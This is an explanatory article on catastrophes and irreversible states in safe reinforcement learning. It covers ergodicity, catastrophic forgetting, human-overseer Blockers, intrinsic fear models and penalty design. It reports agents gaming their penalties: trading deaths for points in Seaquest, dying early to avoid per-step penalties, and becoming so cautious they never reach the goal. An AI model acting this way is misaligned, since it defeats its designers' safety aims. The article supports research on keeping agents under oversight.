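# Catastrophic and irreversible states in safe reinforcement learning

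## What "catastrophe" means to a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of the harm such a program can do to people, property or itself, both while it learns and afterwards. Researchers in this field call the outcomes they most want to avoid catastrophes, and they apply the word to outcomes of very different severity. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) counted every life that a program lost in an Atari video game as a catastrophe, although they also called those lives "inconsequential". In the study of risks to humanity as a whole, an existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction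 or by a state from which it cannot recover. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys rival ways to make that definition precise. The two uses may share nothing but the word, depending on what researchers require of an outcome before they call it a catastrophe.

### The agent and its world

The agent is the program that learns, and its environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the environment is in some state and the agent picks an action. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a next state, which may depend on chance. The standard mathematical model of this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and the rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the rule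 the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and learning means finding a better policy.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends at a depot, where it can stay indefinitely. It can also go to a rough ramp, a pit or a walled garden. The ramp dents the robot, giving a one-time reward of −5, and the robot is back at the depot on the next step. The pit gives a reward of 0 at every step, and the garden gives 1. The pit and the garden are both absorbing states, which an agent can never leave once it has entered.

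To compare these places, the agent needs a way of adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual one is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each later reward. The value of a state is the largest such sum that any policy can expect from there. With γ = 0.9, a steady income of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the depot is worth 10 and so is the garden. The pit is worth 0. The dent is worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4.

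Whether the dent or the pit is worse depends on γ. At γ = 0.5, the depot is worth only 2, the dent is worth −5 + 0.5 × 2 = −4, and the pit is still worth 0, so a robot that had to choose between the dent and the pit would choose the pit. This happens whenever γ is below 5/6, because the discounted future reward lost in the pit is then less than the dent's penalty of 5.

Most experiments also divide time into episodes. An episode is one attempt at the task, such as one game, after which a simulator or a person resets the environment to a starting state. Textbooks represent the end of an episode as an absorbing state that gives zero reward forever, which is formally the same as the pit. A finished game differs from the pit only because a person or simulator outside the MDP starts a new one.

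### Why trial and error needs mistakes

The robot does not begin with the values worked out above, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. A model-free agent learns from its rewards without building a model of how the world works. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) notes that such an agent, without prior knowledge, will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad result.

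Without some kind of help, an agent that learns by trial and error finds out that an action is catastrophic only by taking it. Simulation and imitation can partly avoid this problem. The agent can make its mistakes in a simulator first, but Saunders and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate people accurately for many tasks, and that safety matters most in tasks that involve people. The agent can also start by imitating a human, which is much safer at first, but any gap between the human and the imitation can still produce unsafe actions, and later training by trial and error can introduce new ones.

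How bad that is depends on its long-run effect, which theorists measure by regret. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) defines the regret after T steps as λ\*T − R(T), where λ\* is the best achievable average reward per step and R(T) is the algorithm's expected total reward over those steps. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward approaches λ\*. For the robot at the depot, λ\* is 1. A dent adds 6 to the regret, because the robot gets −5 in a step that could have given it 1. Averaged over a thousand steps, this is 0.006 per step, and it keeps shrinking with more steps. The pit adds 1 to the regret at every step, forever, whatever the robot learns there.

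Bartlett and Tewari say that nobody can give regret guarantees for MDPs in general, because the agent might land in a state from which the best rewards are out of reach. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise concludes that no agent can learn to act well in every possible environment, since some environments contain traps, situations that permanently worsen the best future the agent can achieve. The smallest example is the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. An untried action may lead to Heaven, so the agent can't safely ignore it, but it can't safely try it either.

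According to Plaut and colleagues, nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. Sometimes the assumption takes the form of resets. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* that typical training runs involve thousands or millions of trials, with a reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, so the agent operates on its own for between a few seconds and a few minutes at a time. Sometimes the assumption is built into the definition of regret, which compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. By that measure, a robot at the bottom of the pit incurs no further regret, because no action there is better than any other.

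### Ergodicity

The remaining option is to assume that the agent can always find its own way back. In safe reinforcement learning, the usual name for this assumption is ergodicity. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) defines an MDP as ergodic if the agent can reach any state from any other state by following a suitable policy. Informally, the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. Many exploration methods steer the agent toward states it has rarely visited, which is sensible only if it can come back from them.

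Moldovan and Abbeel complain that their colleagues present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption when it rarely holds in problems of practical interest. For example, a robot helicopter cannot recover by itself after a crash, and a careful skier avoids a valley that has no lift back up. Sharma and colleagues, who count an MDP as reversible only if it is ergodic in this sense, give the less dramatic example of a robot arm that pushes an object out of its reach. Nothing breaks, but no sequence of actions will bring the object back. In the depot world, ergodicity fails at the pit and at the garden.

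Some other papers use "ergodic" differently. Bartlett and Tewari call an MDP ergodic only if the agent can get from any state to any other under *every* policy. They use "communicating" for the weaker condition that, for any two states, *some* policy can take the agent from the first to the second. In a world with just the depot and the dent, the robot can get dented and return, so the world is communicating. It is not ergodic, because a robot whose policy is to stay at the depot forever never reaches the dent.

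A third definition concerns rewards instead of movement. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward process as ergodic if the average over one endless run equals the average over many runs at a single step. Its example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip, and the safe route earns 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route earns only about 8,900 points on average before it is destroyed, while a robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning. The per-trip average leaves out this loss because every trip in it starts with an intact robot.

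### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of earlier learning as it trains on new data. The term appears often in the same papers, but this use of "catastrophic" is unrelated to the others. It describes the loss of skill and doesn't imply harm.

An agent that stores a separate number for every state in a table does not have this problem, since learning about the garden leaves the entry for the pit unchanged. Realistic tasks have too many states for a table, so researchers use neural networks, in which the same adjustable weights serve all the states and a change that improves one estimate can spoil others. Lipton and colleagues explain how this affects a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. As the agent improves, it stops visiting the bad states. Examples of them almost disappear from its training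 data, so the estimates for those states are no longer corrected. The policy can then drift back toward them until the agent suffers the bad outcome again and relearns to avoid it. Lipton and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians every so often to remember that it shouldn't. A large penalty does not break the cycle, because the agent forgets the penalty along with the rest of the experience.

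Saunders and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong. They gave an agent a heavy penalty for each catastrophe but did not block its actions, and its catastrophe rate fell to a low level and stayed there without reaching zero. The problem also affects newer, larger networks. Several recent studies had reported that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked examples. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that old or narrow test sets had made those results look better than they were. They trained models that handle both images and text on a sequence of five tasks released in 2025, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts, and found that standard reinforcement learning still degraded earlier skills. They trace the failure to the usual safeguard,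 a penalty for moving away from the old policy. Common methods compute this penalty on data from the current task, but the forgetting happens on previous tasks.

Catastrophic forgetting can happen without a catastrophe. For example, a model that loses the ability to read financial charts can regain it with more training. But forgetting can also cause a catastrophe, because an agent that has forgotten why it avoided a state may enter it again. An agent playing Pong can then relearn what it forgot, whereas a robot that forgets to avoid a pit may fall in and have no chance to relearn.

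### Four tests for a catastrophe

Someone marking the catastrophes in the depot world could apply at least four reasonable tests, each a simple version of a definition that researchers use.

An overseer could watch the robot and block whatever seems unacceptable. An overseer who pays for repairs and does not want to lose the robot, but is content for it to work in the garden, would block the dent and the pit. Someone who wanted the robot back each evening would block the garden too. Alternatively, a designer could set a limit and mark any event with an immediate cost of at least 5. This catches only the dent. Entering the pit has no immediate cost, and the robot just stops earning reward there, so lowering the limit to 4 or 2 would not catch it either. The designer could assign the pit a cost by hand, but would have to know about it beforehand.

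The other two tests depend on what happens afterward. Under the first, an action is catastrophic if it is irreversible, meaning that no policy can return the agent to where it was. The pit and the garden are both catastrophes by this test. Under the second, an action is catastrophic if it permanently worsens the best achievable future. Only the pit qualifies, because the robot is back at the depot with a value of 10 one step after the dent, and the garden is worth exactly as much as the depot.

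| Outcome | Value at γ = 0.9 | Overseer would block it | Immediate cost of at least 5 | No return | Value permanently lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dent | 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pit | 0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Garden | 10 | no | no | yes | no |

Each of the four tests picks out a different set of outcomes, and no outcome meets all four. People tend to overlook cases like the garden. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a more everyday example, stirring cream into coffee, which nobody can undo but the drinker wanted. It calls an MDP recoverable if the best achievable long-run reward per step is the same from every state. Filling in the pit would make the depot world recoverable, since the best achievable long-run reward would be 1 per step from every state, even though the robot still could not leave the garden.

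In safe reinforcement learning, a catastrophe is not always irreversible, though readers who come from the study of existential risk are likely to assume it is. Plaut and colleagues do use the word for irreparable errors, and remark that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. But much of the literature marks catastrophes by a label or a cost, regardless of whether the agent can recover. Lipton and colleagues define avoidable catastrophes as states that, according to prior knowledge, an optimal policy should visit rarely or never, which can include recoverable states. Saunders and colleagues let the human overseer decide what counts as catastrophic. They say Atari games contain no catastrophic actions, since researchers do not mind if their agents die millions of times while learning, so they stipulated some for their experiments. In Pong, the catastrophe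 was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, which does no harm in the ordinary game and which the agent can reverse by moving the paddle up.

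## Catastrophe as what a human overseer would block

Saunders and colleagues propose that a human oversee a learning agent the way a licensed driver supervises a learner, taking over when a crash looks likely. The driver can do this without a formal definition of a crash, and Saunders and colleagues likewise do not formalise catastrophe. They call an action catastrophic if the overseer would not accept it under any circumstances, even at the start of training. The overseer has to distinguish such actions from merely poor ones, for example by tolerating a car that drives too slowly while it learns but not one that hits a pedestrian.

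There is a good case for letting a person decide what counts as a catastrophe. Accidents in complex settings are too diverse for anyone to write a program that recognises them all. People also act on judgments they could not write down. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an overseer who brakes because the car seems about to crash, without consulting any model of how the car moves. The formal definitions also depend on human judgment, but the designer exercises it earlier, when writing the reward or setting the limit. If the designer of the depot world had left pedestrians out of the reward, running one over would not lower any value or exceed any cost limit, but someone watching the robot would still stop it.

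### From overseer to Blocker

Saunders and colleagues call their scheme human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL). It has three phases.

A human sits between the agent and the environment. At each time step, the human sees the current state *s* and the agent's proposed action *a*. The human lets acceptable actions through. If the action is catastrophic, the human replaces it with a safe action *a*\*, and the agent receives a penalty instead of the reward for that step. The system stores every pair (*s*, *a*) with a label recording whether the human blocked the action.

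The researchers then pause the environment and train a classifier, called the Blocker, on these records to imitate the human's decisions. The Blocker scores each proposed action and blocks any action whose score exceeds a threshold. Since a missed catastrophe is far worse than a needless block, the threshold can start very low and rise only until the agent can learn its task. Once the Blocker performs well on records held back from its training, it permanently replaces the human overseer.

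The Blocker is separate from the agent, so it works with any learning algorithm, and researchers can reuse it on a different agent. It also stays fixed after the handover, so the agent's catastrophic forgetting cannot degrade it. But the agent keeps changing as it learns, and may reach situations that the human never labelled. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back for further rounds when that happens.

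### Three Atari games

They tested the scheme on three games. They defined catastrophe as entering a forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, usually by touching the pursuing Coyote. Two of the researchers acted as overseers for 4.5 hours, with the games slowed down so they could keep up. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Agents without any oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

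In Pong and Space Invaders, the overseen agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000. At the lower rate, an agent that trains for ten million frames would still die about a thousand times.

An early Blocker for Road Runner did much worse than the final version because the agent reached situations unlike those in the Blocker's training data. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among its 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate twentyfold, from 0.002 to 0.0001.

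The Pong Blocker was more robust. Saunders and colleagues applied it to agents with other designs and learning algorithms, and to one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. It blocked every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game.

### Why a penalty is not enough

Blocking would be unnecessary if a large enough penalty did the same job. But the Pong agent that Saunders and colleagues penalised without blocking never stopped causing catastrophes, and neither did its counterparts in the other two games. In Pong and Road Runner the researchers had made the penalty larger than all the reward an agent could collect in an episode, so that no gain could justify a catastrophe. (The Space Invaders agent used an algorithm that cuts every reward to +1 or −1, which makes that comparison weaker.)

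To find out why the penalty failed, the researchers returned to the Pong agent that the Blocker protected and counted how often it *attempted* a catastrophe. They compared a policy that picks its actions partly at random with one that always takes the action it rates highest, and ran each with learning on and off.

| Attempted catastrophes per episode in Pong | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
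| Partly random choice of action | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the highest-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness from the agent's actions did not help while it was still learning. Switching off learning cut the attempts by three quarters with randomness and eliminated them without it. Saunders and colleagues take this as strong evidence of catastrophic forgetting. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. The protected agent had not itself become safe, since without the Blocker, and with its usual settings, it would have caused a catastrophe about once in every 80 episodes.

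### The cost in human time

The scheme saves labour compared with watching an agent throughout its training. For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues estimate 4 hours of labelling against 125 hours of full oversight. But that saving depends on how often the agent misbehaves while someone is watching. Their formula for the human time is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the average time a person needs to label one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

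N was small because the catastrophe was simple, and ρ was small because a new agent often makes mistakes. After about 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the overseers had started with this trained agent, they would have needed 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break, to teach the Blocker this simple rule.

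Overseers therefore spend the most time where catastrophes are rare. The problem was milder in Space Invaders. Once the overseers had blocked the agent from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting examples for those two would take 70 hours, and avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms with deadly ledges, they estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames just to reach all the ledges, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them.

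They suggest several remedies. An agent could deliberately look for catastrophes at the start, while the human is there to block them. Or the system could call the human only near dangerous or unfamiliar states. Plaut and colleagues later proved theorems about an agent that asks for help in this way. Calling the human selectively prevents every catastrophe only if the system never overlooks a new danger when deciding whether to call. If the environment allows delays, the human doesn't have to be present, because the system can hold a suspicious action until someone has reviewed it, as some software agents now wait for approval.

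### When the last moment is too late

Saunders and colleagues call all three Atari catastrophes locally avoidable, meaning that the agent can still prevent them just before they happen. In Pong, for example, the paddle can still move up when it is at the edge of the forbidden zone. The overseer only needs to recognize an imminent catastrophe and choose an action that prevents it, which requires no skill at the game.

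A non-local catastrophe is already unavoidable shortly before it happens. Losing a point in Pong is often like this, because the decisive error comes hundreds of frames before the ball goes past the paddle. To prevent the loss, an overseer would have to recognise that early error, which takes a much better understanding of the game than spotting an imminent loss. Saunders and colleagues left non-local catastrophes out of their experiments and expected their scheme to be less useful for preventing them.

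One way to deal with non-local catastrophes is to give the agent a model of its environment so it can predict where its actions lead. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) took a first step by training a Blocker on the experience of a model-based agent in an island navigation task. This Blocker matched the human's decisions about 20% more accurately, on average, than one trained on a model-free agent's experience, probably because it had seen a better spread of situations.

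In Xu and colleagues' method, the human labels only the catastrophe itself, such as contact with an obstacle, and does not have to work out which earlier moves lead to it. The agent learns several models of how the world responds to its actions. Before each real action, it uses these models to simulate the next steps of its current policy, and a group of Blockers predicts the probability of catastrophe at each simulated step. If the highest probability exceeds a threshold, the system discards the action, and a planner searches for a sequence of actions that earns reward and avoids the danger. The agent takes the first action in that sequence and then repeats the check.

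Xu and colleagues tested the effect of lookahead in two versions of a simulated game called PuckWorld. In both, a puck with a top speed of 0.025 units per step must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In the first version, the puck's speed can change by up to 0.025 per step, so it can stop in one step. In the second, the limit is 0.002, so it needs about 13 steps to stop from full speed. They compared their method with a version of HIRL that had the same Blocker and planner but no lookahead. HIRL coped with the first version but failed in the second because, by the time it blocked an action, the puck could no longer stop in time. With lookahead, the agent had almost no catastrophes in either version. In three harder tasks, with a robot arm and a four-legged robot, lookahead greatly reduced catastrophes but did not eliminate them.

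However, the lookahead has to be long enough, and someone has to know how long that is. Extra steps beyond that length brought little benefit. Thirteen steps are easy to simulate, but a mistake whose consequences appear after months would need an accurate model of everything in between. The labelling took three to five hours per task. Xu and colleagues kept it short by starting the agent near obstacles and not penalising it for hitting them, so that it kept supplying examples. They could do this because a collision in a simulator does no damage.

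### Human takeover in robots and cars

Saunders and colleagues concluded in 2017 that their own implementation would not scale to more complex environments. Human takeover has since become a successful way to train physical robots, but its purpose has shifted from blocking catastrophes to providing examples of how to do the task. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an operator takes control of a robot arm when it is heading for an "unrecoverable or undesirable state" or is merely stuck, and the system learns from the corrections. The system, HIL-SERL, reached near-perfect success after 1 to 2.5 hours of real-world training on tasks such as fitting memory cards and assembling a shelf. It has no Blocker, and the operator intervenes less as the policy improves.

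Operators still had to work hard, but in 2026 researchers automated much of what they did. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) detects unproductive exploration and steers the robot back by itself, which cut human interventions by 57%. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), uses a trained scheduler to switch between the robot's own policy, a routine that guides the arm back to a demonstrated path, and a pre-programmed controller. Across five tasks on a real arm, the human intervention rate was 0.77%, against 54.03% for HIL-SERL, and the average success rate rose from 83.67% to 89.67%. The labour problem looks much smaller than it did in 2017. But these methods rescue a robot that is failing at its task, and a person with an override still has to judge whether something is too dangerous to continue.

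*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to learn more from each takeover. The researchers trained a model to predict when the operator of a robot hand was about to step in, and used it to discourage the hand from entering such situations. The model is related to the learned fear model that Lipton and colleagues had built without an overseer. On a drawer-opening task, the share of steps under human control at the end of training fell from 11.3% to 1.8%. Yin and colleagues kept the prediction out of the reward because, they argue, it reflects the operator's habits and attention as well as real risk. They warn that the method might need recalibration for a more or less cautious operator, since what counts as a catastrophe depends on the overseer, as it did in the depot world.

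Similar methods now work on real roads. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a vehicle from scratch on a university campus, among pedestrians and cyclists, in about two hours. The vehicle had no reward function and learned only from values the system assigned whenever the driver took over: +1 for the driver's action and −1 for the action it replaced. After 80,000 of its 100,000 training steps, it could complete the route without a takeover.

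In a driving simulator, the same method had about 32 crashes during training, compared with about 7,400 for the best standard algorithm. The standard algorithm trained for twenty times as many steps, so the reduction per step is about twelvefold. Some of the remaining crashes may be due to the overseer, since a human who drove the simulator for the same number of steps, without any learning agent, had 23 crashes.

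The largest of these datasets comes from production cars. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, collected 11,162 takeovers in Chinese cities and found that they could not simply treat the driver as right, because drivers sometimes took over late or when the car's plan was reasonable. Ren and colleagues therefore made copies of each correction that began 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, added variations of the car's own plans, and trained a separate model to choose among them. In simulations reconstructed from real drives, the car originally handled 70.87% of difficult scenarios. Training it to imitate the drivers raised this to 75.30%, and training it on the improved corrections raised it to 81.60%. *ROVE* (2026) likewise treats human corrections of humanoid robots as mixed in quality.

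Most takeovers do not mark a catastrophe in the 2017 sense. In the raw logs of Ren and colleagues, 35.8% of takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, and only 22.3% concerned obstacles. A takeover record alone does not show whether the car was about to hit someone or take the wrong exit. Saunders and colleagues had suggested that overseers also explain what made an action catastrophic. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) does something similar for driving by training a model on natural-language descriptions of the conditions that led to a takeover.

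### What the overseer has to know

The other two Atari catastrophes are reversible, like the Pong catastrophe, because a new game restores the barriers and the lost life. The definition does not mention irreversibility, so it covers irreversible harm only if the overseer knows in time that the harm is irreversible.

Some tasks move too fast for a human to block actions in time. Saunders and colleagues had to slow the games down, and they exclude real-world tasks that are inherently fast. In HIL-SERL, a robot learned to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. Real-time correction was impractical for this task, so the researchers supplied 30 recorded demonstrations instead. An overseer who judges one action at a time may also miss a gradual harm that builds up over thousands of actions, each of which looks acceptable.

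It is harder to supply the overseer with knowledge of which actions are catastrophic. An overseer who faces the "Heaven or Hell" choice without knowing which action is which can allow both and risk Hell, or block both and give up Heaven. The Pong overseers could label 120 catastrophes because they had made up the rule themselves. With a real pit, the overseer has to recognise the danger before the robot falls in, from experience with other pits or an understanding of how pits work. An overseer with neither would learn of the danger only when the robot fell in.

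## Catastrophe as a state the agent learns to fear

Lipton and colleagues' method, intrinsic fear, assumes that someone can recognise a catastrophe state once the agent has reached it, and that a good policy would rarely or never go there. An overseer who recognises a pit only after the robot has fallen in cannot block the fall, but can still label it as a catastrophe, which is all the method requires of them. The agent then learns which states tend to come just before a catastrophe. Nobody has to watch the agent act or know a safe alternative to each bad action.

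Lipton and colleagues call these earlier states danger states. A state is a danger state if the agent could reach a catastrophe from it within a set number of steps. This definition only makes sense if the world changes gradually, because if any state could directly follow any other, every state would be a danger state. A parked car, for example, cannot be underwater a second later, so the agent must pass through other states first.

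### Why a large penalty wears off

Catastrophic forgetting weakens the effect of even a large penalty, as it did in Pong. A deep Q-network trains on random samples from a replay buffer, which stores each step (the state, action, reward and next state). The buffer has limited space, so new experiences replace old ones, including the penalised catastrophes.

A replay buffer that keeps every experience only slows the agent's forgetting of catastrophes. If an agent has had 100 catastrophes in ten million steps and trains on batches of 32 experiences, a catastrophe appears about once in 3,000 batches, and all the batches in between adjust the same network.

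Lipton and colleagues designed a small game, Adventure Seeker, to expose the problem. The player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and, at every step, earns a reward equal to its position, which ranges from 0 to 1. Each move shifts the player by 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise. Falling off either end is a catastrophe. The best policy is to go right below some threshold and left above it. In their experiments, a deep Q-network quickly learned to play well, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right, the direction in which the reward rises all the way to the edge.

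### How the fear model works

Besides the replay buffer, an agent with intrinsic fear has two more buffers, one for danger states and one for safe states. A setting called the fear radius, kᵣ, determines how many states before a catastrophe count as dangerous. If an episode ends in a catastrophe at step n, its last kᵣ states go into the danger buffer and its first n − kᵣ states go into the safe buffer. If the episode is shorter than the fear radius, all its states go into the danger buffer. Catastrophes are rare enough that the danger buffer can keep every example.

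After each step, the algorithm trains a classifier F, the fear model. Half of each training batch comes from the danger buffer, labeled 1, and half from the safe buffer, labeled 0. Lipton and colleagues interpret the output F(s) as the probability that state s will lead to a catastrophe within kᵣ steps. F will tend to overestimate this probability, because danger states make up half of the training batches but far less than half of the agent's actual experience.

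The Q-network learns by moving its estimate for each action toward a target. The ordinary target is the reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. Intrinsic fear subtracts a penalty from it:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

The fear factor, λ, sets the size of the penalty. (This formula as printed in the paper omits γ, although the paper's ordinary target includes it.) If the episode ends, the target is r − λ. The algorithm raises λ gradually from 0 because Lipton and colleagues found that this made training more stable.

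The agent now receives a penalty whenever it enters a state that F rates as dangerous, even if no catastrophe follows. With λ = 40, a rating of 0.1 gives a penalty of 4, four times the largest reward available in one step of Adventure Seeker.

### What fear costs in reward

Changing the target changes what the agent is trying to achieve, so it might learn a worse policy. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let η(π) be the average reward per step under policy π. Let π\* be an optimal policy for the original task, and π̃ an optimal policy once the fear penalty is in place. If π\* visits danger states with probability at most ε, then

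η(π̃) ≥ η(π\*) − λε

Under the fear penalty, π\* loses at most λ at each visit to a danger state, or λε on average. π̃ is optimal under the penalty, so it scores at least as well as π\* does. Removing the penalty cannot lower π̃'s score.

If λ = 40 and the best policy spends a fraction ε = 0.001 of its steps in danger, the agent loses at most 0.04 in reward per step. If ε = 0.05, the limit is 2, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 1 per step when rewards lie between 0 and 1. At this λ, the theorem gives a useful limit only if ε is below 1/40.

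That condition is hard to meet in tasks where the best results lie close to the catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues imagine a robot barber that earns more reward for a closer shave. A good barber spends much of the job with the razor against the skin, a small movement away from a cut, so ε would be large. The theorem also does not limit how many catastrophes the agent causes while learning.

A second theorem covers errors in the fear model F. With N labelled examples, the loss from these errors shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Lipton and colleagues also let the agent plan with a discount factor γₚ smaller than the true γ, which adds a term (γ − γₚ)/(1 − γₚ) that doesn't shrink with more data. For γ = 0.99 and γₚ = 0.95, this term is 0.8. Their claim that the loss vanishes as N grows therefore holds only if the two discount factors are equal. The proof also concerns errors on the states that the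 finished policy visits, whereas F is trained on states that earlier policies visited.

### Two toy problems and three Atari games

In Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5 and λ = 40. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped dying within 14 runs.

Cart-Pole was harder. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and a catastrophe occurs if the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. An ordinary deep Q-network settles into a constant rate of catastrophes. With a fear radius of 5, some agents survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model flagged exactly the five moves before each catastrophe, when it was too late to save the pole. In the better runs, it often gave intermediate values, between 0.1 and 0.5, which probably gave the agent more information about which direction was safer. When the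 radius was widened to 20, the agents did far better than those without a fear model.

The fear radius therefore has to exceed the time the agent needs to correct its course. The same problem limited Blockers without lookahead in PuckWorld, where the puck could not stop in time. Intrinsic fear needs no model of how the world responds to actions, but somebody still has to choose the radius. In Cart-Pole, the researchers found a good value by watching agents fail.

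Lipton and colleagues also tried to remedy forgetting more directly by replaying the catastrophic experiences more often, but this brought no improvement over the ordinary network. The result suggests that forgetting is not the whole problem, since the agent kept training on its catastrophes. It seems to have needed the earlier warning as well.

In three Atari games, with a radius of 5 and λ = 0.5, the agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than those without. In Asteroids, they also had fewer catastrophes. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the fear model helped mainly by making the task learnable. An agent exploring at random never got across in the time allowed and so earned no reward, whereas the agent with fear improved quickly.

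The Seaquest result matters most for safety because intrinsic fear would look like a success if judged by score alone. In the game, the player swims underwater, shoots fish for points, and dies by touching a fish or running out of oxygen. Intrinsic fear raised the reward considerably, but the catastrophe rate stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way of playing that accepts deaths in exchange for points.

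### When reward outbids the penalty

Such a trade is possible because the fear penalty is subtracted from the reward. With λ = 0.5, five steps in which danger is certain reduce the total by 2.5, so a policy that gains more than 2.5 in reward by taking the risk still has a higher total.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculated how large a penalty has to be to prevent this. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a safety violation but every possible sequence of actions leads to one, like that of a car too close to a pedestrian to stop. They assume that a violation follows within H steps, and that the agent then receives −C at every step forever. At best, an agent that enters an irrecoverable state collects the maximum reward for H steps before the penalties begin. At worst, an agent that stays safe collects the minimum reward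 forever. The safe agent still does better if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. The delay H has a dramatic effect. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives the following thresholds.

| Steps until the violation (H) | Penalty per step (C) | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
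| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

A penalty large enough for a car about to crash would be far too small for a mistake whose consequences take a thousand steps to appear. Thomas and colleagues also assume that actions have certain outcomes and that an engineer can list the unsafe states. If outcomes depend on chance, an agent facing any finite penalty will accept some risk for a large enough gain. With a penalty of 1,000, for example, it will accept a one-in-10,000 chance of incurring it for any gain above 0.1. A constrained MDP avoids this particular trade by keeping the cost function separate from the reward.

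A penalty for entering an unsafe state can also fail to deter an agent if avoiding that state brings larger penalties. In an example from *ROSARL* (2023), an agent that receives −1 for entering an unsafe state goes there every time, to avoid lingering somewhere else. The safe route becomes optimal only when the penalty exceeds 2. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with one of the fear signals they tested. The signal was slightly negative at every step, so the total penalty grew the longer the agent survived. Dying early became the best policy, and the average episode fell from 115 steps to 61.

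A penalty large enough to outweigh any reward can instead make the agent too cautious to complete its task. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross an island without stepping into the water. After some early penalties, it rated every square as risky and moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start, where it was safe but never reached the goal.

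### Learning fear from someone else's mistakes

Every example in Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer came from a catastrophe that the agent had caused. An Atari agent can use those examples because it gets another life or another game, but a robot that has fallen into the pit gets no further attempts.

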